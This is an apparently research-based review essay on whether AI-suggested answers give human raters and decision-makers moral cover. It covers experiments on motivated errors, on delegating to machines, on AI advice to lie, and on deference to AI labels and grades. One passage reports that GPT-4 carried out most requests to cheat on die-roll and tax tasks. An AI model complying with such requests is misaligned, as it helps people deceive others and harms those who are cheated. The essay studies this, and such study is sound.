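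Quartz reports that participants were more prone to anchoring when it left them better off. Anchoring is usually the innocent explanation for following a suggestion. But if people anchor more when it benefits them, evidence that a rater anchored on the model's answer does not settle whether the rater was also making excuses.

The results of *Motivated Errors* have held up in outside checks so far. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every reported result exactly from the original data and code. But some essential data on individual participants were missing, so they could not thoroughly test whether the results depended on particular analytical choices. They also did not repeat the experiments with new participants.

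It is less clear whether people make convenient mistakes by looking away from the unwelcome fact or by seeing it and reporting something else. In *Loss framing increases self-serving mistakes*, Leib, Pittarello and colleagues (2019) tracked people's eye movements during a task in which mistakes could benefit them. Describing the payment as a possible loss rather than a possible gain did not make people look more at the tempting information, but it did make them more likely to report it. So eye-tracking data showing that a rater looked at the whole item would not rule out a self-serving judgment.

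### Advisers who learn their bonus first

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the effect of a bonus on advice depends on when advisers learn about it. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client who knew less than they did, and received a bonus for recommending a particular one. The investments differed in both risk and average return, so advisers could argue for either. Some advisers learned about the bonus before they looked at the investments. Others looked first and formed a private opinion before learning which recommendation paid the bonus. The bonus distorted advice more when advisers knew about it from the start.

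The order in which advisers evaluate the investments and learn about the bonus separates self-deception from ordinary lying. Both groups know the investments and the same bonus by the time they make a recommendation, so the order won't affect advisers who would say anything for money or those who are perfectly honest. It can only affect advisers whose advice depends on what they knew while they were forming an opinion. Those who already know about the bonus can find merits in the investment that pays it and recommend that investment sincerely, or nearly so. Those who have already concluded that the other investment is better must go against their own opinion to take the bonus, which is harder to do with a clear conscience.

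Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, repeated the comparison with products whose value advisers could calculate. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance of paying $2 was equally likely to be 80% or 40%. The adviser saw one random draw from B. If the draw paid nothing, the probability that B was the 40% version rose to 75%. B would then pay the client only half the time, so A was the better choice. If the draw paid $2, B would pay two thirds of the time and was the better choice. The adviser earned 15 cents for recommending one of the two.

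When the draw and the commission pointed to different products, 79% of advisers who had seen the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who had seen the draw first. The order made no significant difference when the adviser's interests matched the client's (89% and 86%). In further versions of the experiment, raising the payments tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of order.

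These numbers are limited as evidence about excuses. Most advisers recommended the product that paid them even when they saw the draw before learning the commission, so much of the bad advice did not depend on learning the commission early. Some of it was probably not due to greed either, because advisers generally liked product A.

An innocent mistake could also explain the gap of 17 percentage points. People often give more attention to whatever they see first, so an adviser who sees the commission first may barely notice the draw. Without the draw, the products look equally good, since each pays $2 with a probability of 60%, and taking the commission seems harmless. Advisers who made this mistake would produce the same gap without deceiving anyone, because ignoring the draw changes the recommendation only when the draw conflicts with the commission.

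Saccardo and Serra-Garcia measured how advisers updated their beliefs. On a scale where 1 means adjusting beliefs exactly as the evidence required, advisers scored 0.38 for draws that suited their commission and 0.31 for draws that went against it. The gap is small but statistically significant, and inattention alone should affect welcome and unwelcome news equally. However, advisers who chose to see the commission first, and got their choice, reacted less to both kinds of draw than those who chose to see the draw first. This looks like a general loss of attention, perhaps with a little wishful thinking. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call the evidence that advisers exploited the loss of attention "suggestive, though weak".

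### Paying to see the money first

Many advisers cared about the order. When the choice was free, 55% of ordinary online participants and 45% of people who said they worked in finance or law asked to see the commission first. Some of them may have been indifferent, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia charged five cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. 41% still paid to see the commission first, and in a separate group 30% paid to see the draw first.

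People in economics experiments rarely pay to delay news about their own earnings. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe this choice as a commitment to moral behaviour, and the advisers' explanations support that description. Of those who asked to see the draw first, 41% of the ordinary participants and 53% of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 5% and 7% of those who asked to see the commission first. In a later task, 54.5% of those who had preferred to see the draw first also chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with about 31% of the rest.

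It is harder to establish why advisers wanted to see the commission first. Some may have been planning to deceive themselves, but many were probably just curious about their pay, and 36% said they were interested in the commission. When one test of planning cut the commission to one cent, only 13% paid five cents to see it first. This is weak evidence of planning, because even a curious adviser had little reason to pay five cents to learn early about one cent. Doubling the commission to 30 cents raised the share who paid from 41% to only 44%.

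A lottery sometimes overruled advisers' choice of order, which allowed a comparison between advisers who wanted the same order but saw different ones. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who did were 9.8 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them. Among advisers who wanted to see the draw first, those who did were 9 points less likely to recommend that product. Seeing the commission first therefore affected recommendations even among advisers who had asked for it, although some philosophers have argued that people cannot set out to deceive themselves because knowing the plan would spoil it.

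### What a suggestion would add

No participants in these experiments received a suggested answer from a machine. They built their own excuses from an arbitrary pay rate, a risk or a confusing sum. Applying the results to raters is therefore an extrapolation, but a model by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia makes it more precise. In simplified form, an adviser takes a commission *b* if it is at least as large as *m* × *r*, where *m* is the guilt of knowingly giving bad advice and *r* is how likely the adviser thinks it is that the advice is bad. For a rater, *b* could be the time saved by ticking "correct", and *r* the chance that "correct" is wrong. A suggested answer of "correct" lowers *r*, and therefore the guilt, *m* × *r*.

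How far a suggestion can lower *r* depends on the item. If a model is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's own reasons for doubt, a rater who is 98% sure that an answer is wrong should still be about 92% sure after the model marks it "correct". A rater who is only 60% sure should drop to about 27%. A convenient suggestion should therefore matter most in ambiguous cases, where it gives the rater a reason that the item itself does not rule out.

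But these figures are for a rater with no motive. Anyone who updates honestly will also follow suggestions more on ambiguous items, so that pattern alone is not evidence of excuse-making. If raters' beliefs are motivated, they should also give more weight to a suggestion that benefits them than to an equally reliable one that goes against their interests. The advisers in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's study reacted about a quarter more strongly to welcome draws than to unwelcome ones. If raters were similar, the difference would be easy to miss in a small study but would add up over a large set of labels.

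AI suggestions may also provide little extra cover on the most ambiguous items, where a rater can find a reason for either verdict unaided. Konow's dictators decided on their own that arbitrary credits mattered. A suggestion would add more where the rater has doubts about the convenient verdict and can't easily think of an argument for it. Exley and Kessler's finding about worthless signals suggests that the argument would not have to be good. A model no better than chance could still provide cover, as long as the rater did not examine its record closely.

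The order of information is likely to bias raters too. People who earn a fixed sum per item know before they start that a quick verdict pays better. If accepting the suggestion is the quick option, they also learn from it which verdict pays better on that item. In an extra test, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia put the draw and the commission on the same screen, and advisers behaved much as they did when they saw the commission first. Raters who see an item and a suggested label together may likewise read the item already knowing which answer would be quicker.

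## Evidence that people shift responsibility to agents and machines

The dictators and advisers in these experiments made the convenient choice themselves and had to find their own reasons for it. Delegating the choice to someone else may also give people moral cover. Economists first studied delegation to human agents, and later researchers replaced the agents with machines.

### Hiring someone else to decide

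Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which people had repeated chances to share money with a recipient. Some decided the amounts themselves, and others hired agents to decide. When agents decided, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing. Sharing money takes no expertise, so people weren't hiring the agents for their skill. Someone who would feel bad about choosing to give nothing could instead hire an agent who made that choice.

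The agents may have felt innocent too. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe the usual explanation, which is that the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels they are just carrying out orders. Together they can treat the recipient worse than either would alone. Competition may also play a part, because an agent who wants more work has a reason to give the recipient little.

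Bartling and Fischbacher ran an experiment to measure whom people blame when a decision can be delegated. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player, and 1 point each to two recipients. The dictator could choose either split or pass the decision to the second player. Afterwards, one recipient, picked at random, could give up one point to take up to seven points away from the other players. They used these deductions as a measure of blame.

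Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split directly. If the dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictator lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points after deductions, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

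Each version had only about 35 dictators, but the effect persisted when other students played ten rounds. Recipients kept sparing the dictators who delegated, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Regner suspected that excuses might lose their effect with repetition, but delegation kept working, at least as protection from other people.

Whether delegation eased anyone's conscience is much less clear. Dictators who delegated to feel less guilty would have had the same reason to do so when recipients could not retaliate, yet in that case 66% of dictators chose the unfair split themselves. Most of the delegation in this game therefore looks like a way to avoid other people's anger, which makes it weak evidence about raters whose verdicts nobody will trace to them.

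In another version, dictators could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time, as often as the human delegates had chosen it. When the die produced the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when the dictator had chosen it directly. Delegating to the die protected dictators somewhat, but less than delegating to a person did.

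Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. The probability of the bad outcome can rise as the game proceeds, and a player's responsibility is their share of the total rise. The measure assigns responsibility only to people, so a die doesn't reduce anyone's share.

Oddly, this measure makes a careless rater less responsible when other raters are careless too. Suppose a model wrongly marks 10% of answers "correct", raters accept 90% of those wrong marks, and there are no other errors. Before the model judges an answer, the chance of a wrong label is 9%. A wrong mark raises it to 90%, and a rater's acceptance raises it to 100%. The rater accounts for 10 of the 91 percentage points, or about 11% of the responsibility. If raters accepted only 20% of wrong marks, the chance would rise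 from 2% to 20% and then to 100%, and a rater who accepted one would carry about 82%. This result depends on people thinking that a model can hold responsibility. If they see it as a chance device, like a die, the rater carries all of the responsibility in both cases.

### Telling a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on delegating to machines, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release of the same title. In the main experiments, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned the reported number in cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

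In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a machine report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, differed only in that delegating was optional. The results were very similar, even though the machine rows for the second study include only people who chose to delegate.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants | 95% confidence intervals (delegation required / optional) |
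|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% | 90–98% / 93–99% |
| Machine given rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% / 67–84% |
| Machine given examples | Chose one of three sets of training data: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% | 43–60% / 37–58% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% / 10–25% |

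Köbis and colleagues explain these differences by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out the details, while someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie. The fall from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the person has stated the lie in writing. Having a machine submit the false report may make lying easier even when the person has specified exactly what to report.

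The lowest figure needs some caution because the interfaces did not make honesty equally easy to choose. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so a person choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Participants don't seem to have chosen at random, since the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that between a third and a half of the cheaters in this condition cheated as much as possible. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants or their machines reported. Still, a person who set the dial one notch away from accuracy may only have been avoiding an extreme.

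The second study also found evidence against the idea that people seek moral cover. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. In two later studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. People took advantage of a vague interface when they had one, but showed little sign of wanting one beforehand. This may not matter much for rating work, because the developer usually decides whether raters see suggestions.

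The researchers asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, among other questions about moral emotions, and found no clear pattern in the answers. Moral cover is one explanation of why people cheated more when they delegated, but the experiments did not show directly that delegating reduces guilt.

The vagueness of instructions may matter more than whether a machine or a human receives them. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules, and instructions to humans and to machines did not differ significantly. A fourth study used a mock tax return in which 35% of declared earnings went to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine meant it to declare 82.9% of their earnings, compared with 85.0% for people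 who instructed a human, a small but statistically significant difference.

The agents differed much more in how often they complied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents carried out 42% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax study, the figures were 26% and 61%. A colleague who is asked to approve a bad label might refuse, and a machine is less likely to. This difference matters less for suggested answers, because a rater doesn't usually ask the model for a particular verdict.

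In a supplementary study, participants saw how several agents had reported earlier die rolls and picked one to report for them, without giving it any instructions. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This way, they never had to ask for a lie, much as Hamman and colleagues' participants never had to name a stingy amount.

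### Handing a machine the choice between people

Cheating in the die-roll task costs only the experimenters money, whereas selfishness in a dictator game leaves the recipient with less. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less. A control condition used the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that many people see an AI as able to take on moral responsibility, and that involving one makes selfishness morally easier.

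Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may already have differed from the rest. Tontrup and Sprigman's partial answer is that prosocial people, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it, which should have raised the amounts given. But someone who is usually generous may have involved ChatGPT because they wanted to keep more money on this occasion. In that case, ChatGPT might have made the choice more comfortable without changing it. Randomly assigning participants to use ChatGPT would settle the question better than comparing personalities.

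People who involved ChatGPT also tended to hold it more responsible for the transfer. That fits the idea of moral cover, but it's unclear which came first. They may have delegated because they already thought the AI could take responsibility, or delegating may have led them to think so.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, looked at such beliefs more directly in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant faced a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some only to an AI and others only to another participant. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten, and nobody's own earnings depended on the decision.

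Among students, 17% delegated to the AI when they could, compared with 6.75% who delegated to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. This is surprising because earlier studies found that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions. But most of those studies asked people to judge hypothetical cases, and people may feel differently when they have to make a hard decision themselves.

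Hüholt and Szech suspected that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can hand the decision over. To test this, the researchers told some participants that the donation was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate a real decision to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the AI's average rating was 2.47 whether the decision was real or hypothetical. People seem to rate an AI's moral judgment slightly higher when they can hand it a real decision. Prior opinions about AI can't easily explain this pattern, since the researchers assigned the conditions at random.

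The effect is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. It may also have an innocent explanation, since a real decision gives people a reason to think harder about whether the AI could help, and some may have honestly concluded that it could. The students' reasons for delegating are also ambiguous. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision, and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Students who said the AI would decide better may have believed it, or they may have been giving a more respectable reason for wanting to hand over responsibility.

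Participants had no money to gain, so their choices were not selfish in the ordinary sense. In the larger samples, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This result fits the idea that people use machines to avoid hard choices at least as well as it fits the idea that they use them to excuse self-serving ones.

Other evidence counts against moral cover. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes first results from a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, who also led the die-roll experiments. They planned to recruit 3,200 participants for four games, in which people either played for themselves or delegated to an AI agent that they controlled through rules, goals, training data or written prompts. Delegating increased prosocial choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three games,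 where each player's earnings depend on what another player does.

The centre's account gives no effect sizes, so we can't yet weigh this result precisely. But moral cover should be easiest to see in the dictator game, because the dictator doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so giving less can only be selfish. In the other games, a person might cooperate less because they expect the other player to take advantage. Giving rose in the dictator game, when it should have fallen if delegation mainly lowered the guilt of selfishness.

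One possible reason is that instructing an agent makes people think about a general policy, and endorsing a generous policy may be easier than making a generous gift. Another is that participants kept full control of the agent, which left them little room to shift responsibility to it. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants gave less in a similar game, but there the AI dealt with the recipient, which may have put more distance between giver and recipient. Until an experiment compares these arrangements directly, the safest reading is that delegating to a machine can make people more or less generous, depending on how they do it.

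RC Trust also reports that participants in all four games were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. A desire for profit explains this without assuming that they felt guilt. Raters might likewise learn to accept suggestions simply because doing so has paid well before.

### Why accepting a suggestion is different

A person who delegates leaves the final choice to somebody or something else, whereas a rater who accepts a suggestion makes the final choice. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, recipients mostly punished whoever made that choice. When the dictator delegated, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the second player, who made the final choice, lost 3.96. Delegation may therefore shift blame onto people in the rater's position. However, the second player had a free choice and no advice, and people may judge somebody who follows advice more gently, or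 more harshly if checking the advice was the job.

Delegation also hides details from the person who delegates. A participant who turned the dial towards profit didn't know which numbers the machine would report. A rater can see the suggested verdict, and usually the item as well, so pleading ignorance is harder, though the rater can still decline to look closely at what is on the screen.

An AI suggestion is a better excuse than delegation in one respect. People who delegate selfishly have to act to get the selfish result, even if they only choose an agent or turn a dial. If the model's unprompted suggestion is the verdict that suits the raters, they can tell themselves that the idea was not theirs.

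Some rating software lets raters delegate in practice, either by accepting a whole page of suggestions with one click or by telling the system to approve everything above a certain confidence level. The results on goal-setting apply more directly to these raters than to those who confirm each answer separately.

### Advice to lie

Experiments on advice are a closer match, because the person who receives the advice still makes the decision. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether a machine's advice can make people dishonest, using GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. Current models write far better, but the experiment depended less on the model's ability than on how people used a short text that encouraged them to lie.

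In one study, 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported 1 was worth £0.50 and a reported 6 was worth £3, although the researchers paid only one participant in ten. Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice, written by GPT-J or another person, that encouraged either honesty or lying. If everyone had been honest, reports would have averaged 3.5. They averaged 3.99 with no advice and 4.60 after GPT-J's advice to lie. The share of participants reporting a 6 rose from 21% to 32%.

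Human advice to lie had almost the same effect, with an average of 4.59. Knowing whether a human or an AI had written the advice made no difference. In a separate test, participants who had not been told the source guessed it correctly 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

Reports averaged 4.01 after honest advice from GPT-J and 3.93 after honest advice from humans, and neither average was clearly different from the average without advice. If participants had simply deferred to the adviser, honest advice should have lowered reports, and there was room for them to fall. Participants followed advice only when it favoured the choice that paid. Leib and colleagues suggest that participants used this advice as a justification.

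The design also rules out two of the innocent ways a suggestion can mislead a rater. Participants saw the die for themselves after reading the advice, so the advice couldn't change what they believed about the roll. They also couldn't have anchored on a suggested number, because the researchers had banned numbers from the advice. The same behaviour would be much harder to interpret in rating work, where raters are usually unsure of the answer and a suggestion can affect what they believe it is.

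It is less certain that participants felt excused. Those who knew the source rated lying as more justifiable after advice to lie than after honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale), and as more common and appropriate. They could have lied because the advice made lying seem normal, without feeling guilt that needed an excuse. They might also have taken the advice as a sign that the experimenters didn't mind. Because participants gave these ratings after the die roll, some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had already done, so Leib and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion from the ratings.

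Participants held themselves mostly responsible. On a scale from 0 (participant fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible), the average was about 28, and it was nearly the same for AI and human advisers. People may be more inclined to share the blame for their own misdeeds. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Dong and Bocian in which people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's.

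### Predictions, and decisions left uncorrected

What a machine tells people before they choose does not always work as an excuse. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained a model on about 15,700 earlier dictator-game decisions to predict how much a person would give from their age, income and other details. In an experiment with 754 people, some saw a prediction before choosing how many of 200 points to give, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points". Those who received the prediction directly from the AI gave 31.5% of their money on average, while those who received no prediction gave 35.8%.

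Another group gave even less, roughly 29%, after learning that a human expert had tried the tool, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. A prediction could excuse giving less, because someone who learns that the model expects 51 to 100 points might feel that 51 is enough, but this group had no prediction to use as an excuse. Gorny and colleagues attribute the results to reactance, people's tendency to push back when something seems to threaten their freedom.

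Reactance also has a problem as an explanation, because a person can defy a prediction by giving more as easily as by giving less. Most of the people who received predictions had room to do either, and on average they moved toward giving less, which saved them money. Resentment and self-interest may both have played a part. In any case, the result doesn't apply neatly to raters, because a model that labels an answer "correct" is making a prediction about the answer, not the rater.

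Krügel and colleagues' experiment on algorithms as "partners in crime" (2023) is closer to the case of a rater who leaves a suggestion unchanged. Hüholt and Szech report that its participants did not correct a machine's decision when the decision benefited them. They also cite Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), who found that sharing a decision with a machine increased selfishness about as much as sharing it with another person, a result similar to that of the game in which two dictators decided together. But participants did not feel significantly more or less responsible on a team with a machine than on a team of only people.

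A person who was simply greedy would also leave a machine's profitable mistake uncorrected. To show that the machine provided moral cover, an experiment would need a second group who faced the same choice without the machine's decision in place. If that group were just as willing to enter the profitable answer themselves, the machine saved the first group some effort but did not give them moral cover.

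## The view that suggestions mislead raters without excusing them

Raters also follow AI suggestions when they gain nothing from the suggested verdict. If raters usually accept suggestions because of anchoring, saved effort and trust in the model, a rater who accepts a suggestion that benefits them may not have been looking for an excuse.

The problem is older than AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) borrow a framework from survey research on "dependent verification", in which a checker sees the code already assigned to a survey answer. According to the framework, checkers miss errors because they try to save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, like or trust the source, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that unaided labellers tend to make scattered errors, while people who review a machine's labels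 make more systematic ones, which don't average out when more labels are added.

### Labels that drift toward the model's

In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, seven groups of crowd workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts each, with five people per excerpt, which makes 7,000 annotations. (The full text counts 410 raters, while Schroeder and colleagues give 350 in the published abstract, or 50 per group.)

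The researchers counted a theme as the crowd's answer if at least three of the five raters chose it. In the main experiment, crowds chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they saw no suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the form displayed the suggestions. All five raters agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when unaided, and on 38% when the form had already highlighted them.

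A shift this large can change what the data seem to show. Unaided crowds found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while crowds that read GPT-4's list found 19. The shift also makes the model look better. Researchers often grade a model by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses human labels or adds labels that people didn't choose. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of a crowd that had seen its suggestions.

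In the main experiment, raters with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, although they did no better on test questions. Confidence alone wouldn't rule out a convenient belief, but these judgments don't look self-serving, because nothing in the task rewarded one theme over another and the suggestions didn't save the raters time.

Schroeder and colleagues point to anchoring, which is strongest when the first answer a person sees is plausible. A rater without suggestions has to decide which of 20 themes fit the excerpt, while a rater who sees a suggested theme may only check whether it fits and look for words that support it. But the experiment can't separate anchoring from other honest influences. Some raters may have trusted the suggestions, and for others the suggestions may have been reminders of themes they had overlooked. Telling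 raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, which suggests that the AI's reputation was not the main influence.

"Misled" may also be too strong a word, because the task had no agreed right answers. GPT-4 and Llama, the other model in the experiment, agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unaided crowd (0.47 and 0.44). The suggestions therefore seem to have drawn raters toward a reading that the two models partly shared, and that reading could be better or worse than the raters' own.

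### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports, a task with right answers. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a value that supposedly came from an AI, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew which were wrong. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value when they marked an error.

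Participants who had to type a value rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues see this as a sign that people take shortcuts when correcting the AI costs effort. However, these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. (A regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors found no difference in accuracy.)

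The accuracy score covered the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. If the typing requirement raises the share of wrong suggestions that people accept by *u* and lowers the share of correct suggestions that they reject by *o*, accuracy changes by (3*o* − 4*u*)/7. It can therefore rise only if *o* is more than a third larger than *u*. In the raw figures, then, the typing requirement reduced the rate of mistaken rejections more than the rate of justified ones. One innocent explanation is that people who must supply a better number have to look for it, and sometimes find that the AI's number was right.

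Whether the result counts against the excuse view depends on whether saved effort is a stake. It probably was for these participants, who received £1.95 for the task and earned nothing more for the time they spent on corrections. Beck and colleagues randomly varied the effort a correction required, and some verdicts changed with it. At least some of those verdicts fit the definition of a self-serving judgment, since they saved the participant work and the participant would have decided differently if rejecting the suggestion had been as easy as accepting it.

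But an AI's suggestion gives moral cover only if it also makes it easier to avoid the work with a clear conscience, and this experiment can't test that because everybody saw a suggestion. Survey research gives some reason to doubt it. Beck and colleagues cite studies in which people misreported in surveys when certain answers would have led to extra questions. No machine had suggested an answer to them, so people can evidently avoid work without a suggestion. Still, few people would feel guilty about skipping survey questions, and cover matters only when there is guilt or blame to reduce.

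In *Bias in the Loop*, the researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Participants who were knowingly careless should have taken more care when accuracy could earn them money, so the result supports the view that the errors were honest. The support is weak, because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only about 7.5 pence.

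Many participants may not have seen the errors, in which case they didn't need an excuse for accepting the suggestions. They caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. They also spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

### Trust and obedience

*Deference* means accepting a suggestion because its source seems competent or authoritative. Beck and colleagues found some evidence of it. A week before the task, 1,230 of their participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

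Scepticism helped in this experiment because most of the suggestions that counted toward the score were wrong. With an assistant as accurate as the one Jain and colleagues tested, it might have lowered accuracy. Participants' trust also didn't seem to depend on the AI's record. Those who saw three wrong suggestions at the start treated later suggestions much like those who had seen three correct ones, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the errors.

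People may obey a machine even at their own expense. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, gave 977 Americans 20 coins each, worth $0.10 apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed, which took 12 seconds and cost $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody, but 64.3% of participants followed it when they learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, and 63.9% when they learned that another participant had.

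Nobody could have used this rule as an excuse to take more money, so the experiment shows that people can follow an instruction attributed to a machine without a selfish motive. It is weaker evidence about trust in AI, because people obeyed an anonymous stranger just as often, and neither their attitudes to AI nor their trust in the rule setter explained who complied. Most who complied may have been respecting the rule itself or doing what they thought others would do.

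A rule is also different from advice. In the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie raised people's reports, but advice to be honest did not lower them. A suggested label is usually closer to advice, but accepting one may start to feel like following a rule if an employer tells raters to depart from suggestions only for good reason.

People whose job is to judge do not always defer to AI suggestions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it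 looks. Experts can therefore misuse a suggestion by reasoning poorly about evidence, without being deferential or self-serving.

### Harsh and generous marks from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source of a wrong grade affects how well teachers correct it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, while in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2.

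Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

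For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger when the mark supposedly came from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks there was no clear difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate analysis of both versions together did find that the effect of the AI label depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient.

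Anchoring explains only part of this pattern. The suggested mark was always 5, three points from the fair mark, so anchoring could explain why teachers in every group corrected it only partly. It can't explain why the same number influenced teachers more when it came from an AI, or why this happened only when the mark was harsh. The experiment also had no group that graded without a suggestion, so even the part of the gap common to every group may reflect the teachers' own standards. The gaps were larger for lenient marks whatever the source, which might mean that teachers prefer to be generous.

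Deference fits better, provided that strictness makes an AI look competent. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, gives this explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers also rated the grader after they had given their own mark. By the researchers' estimate, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the two ratings overlap.)

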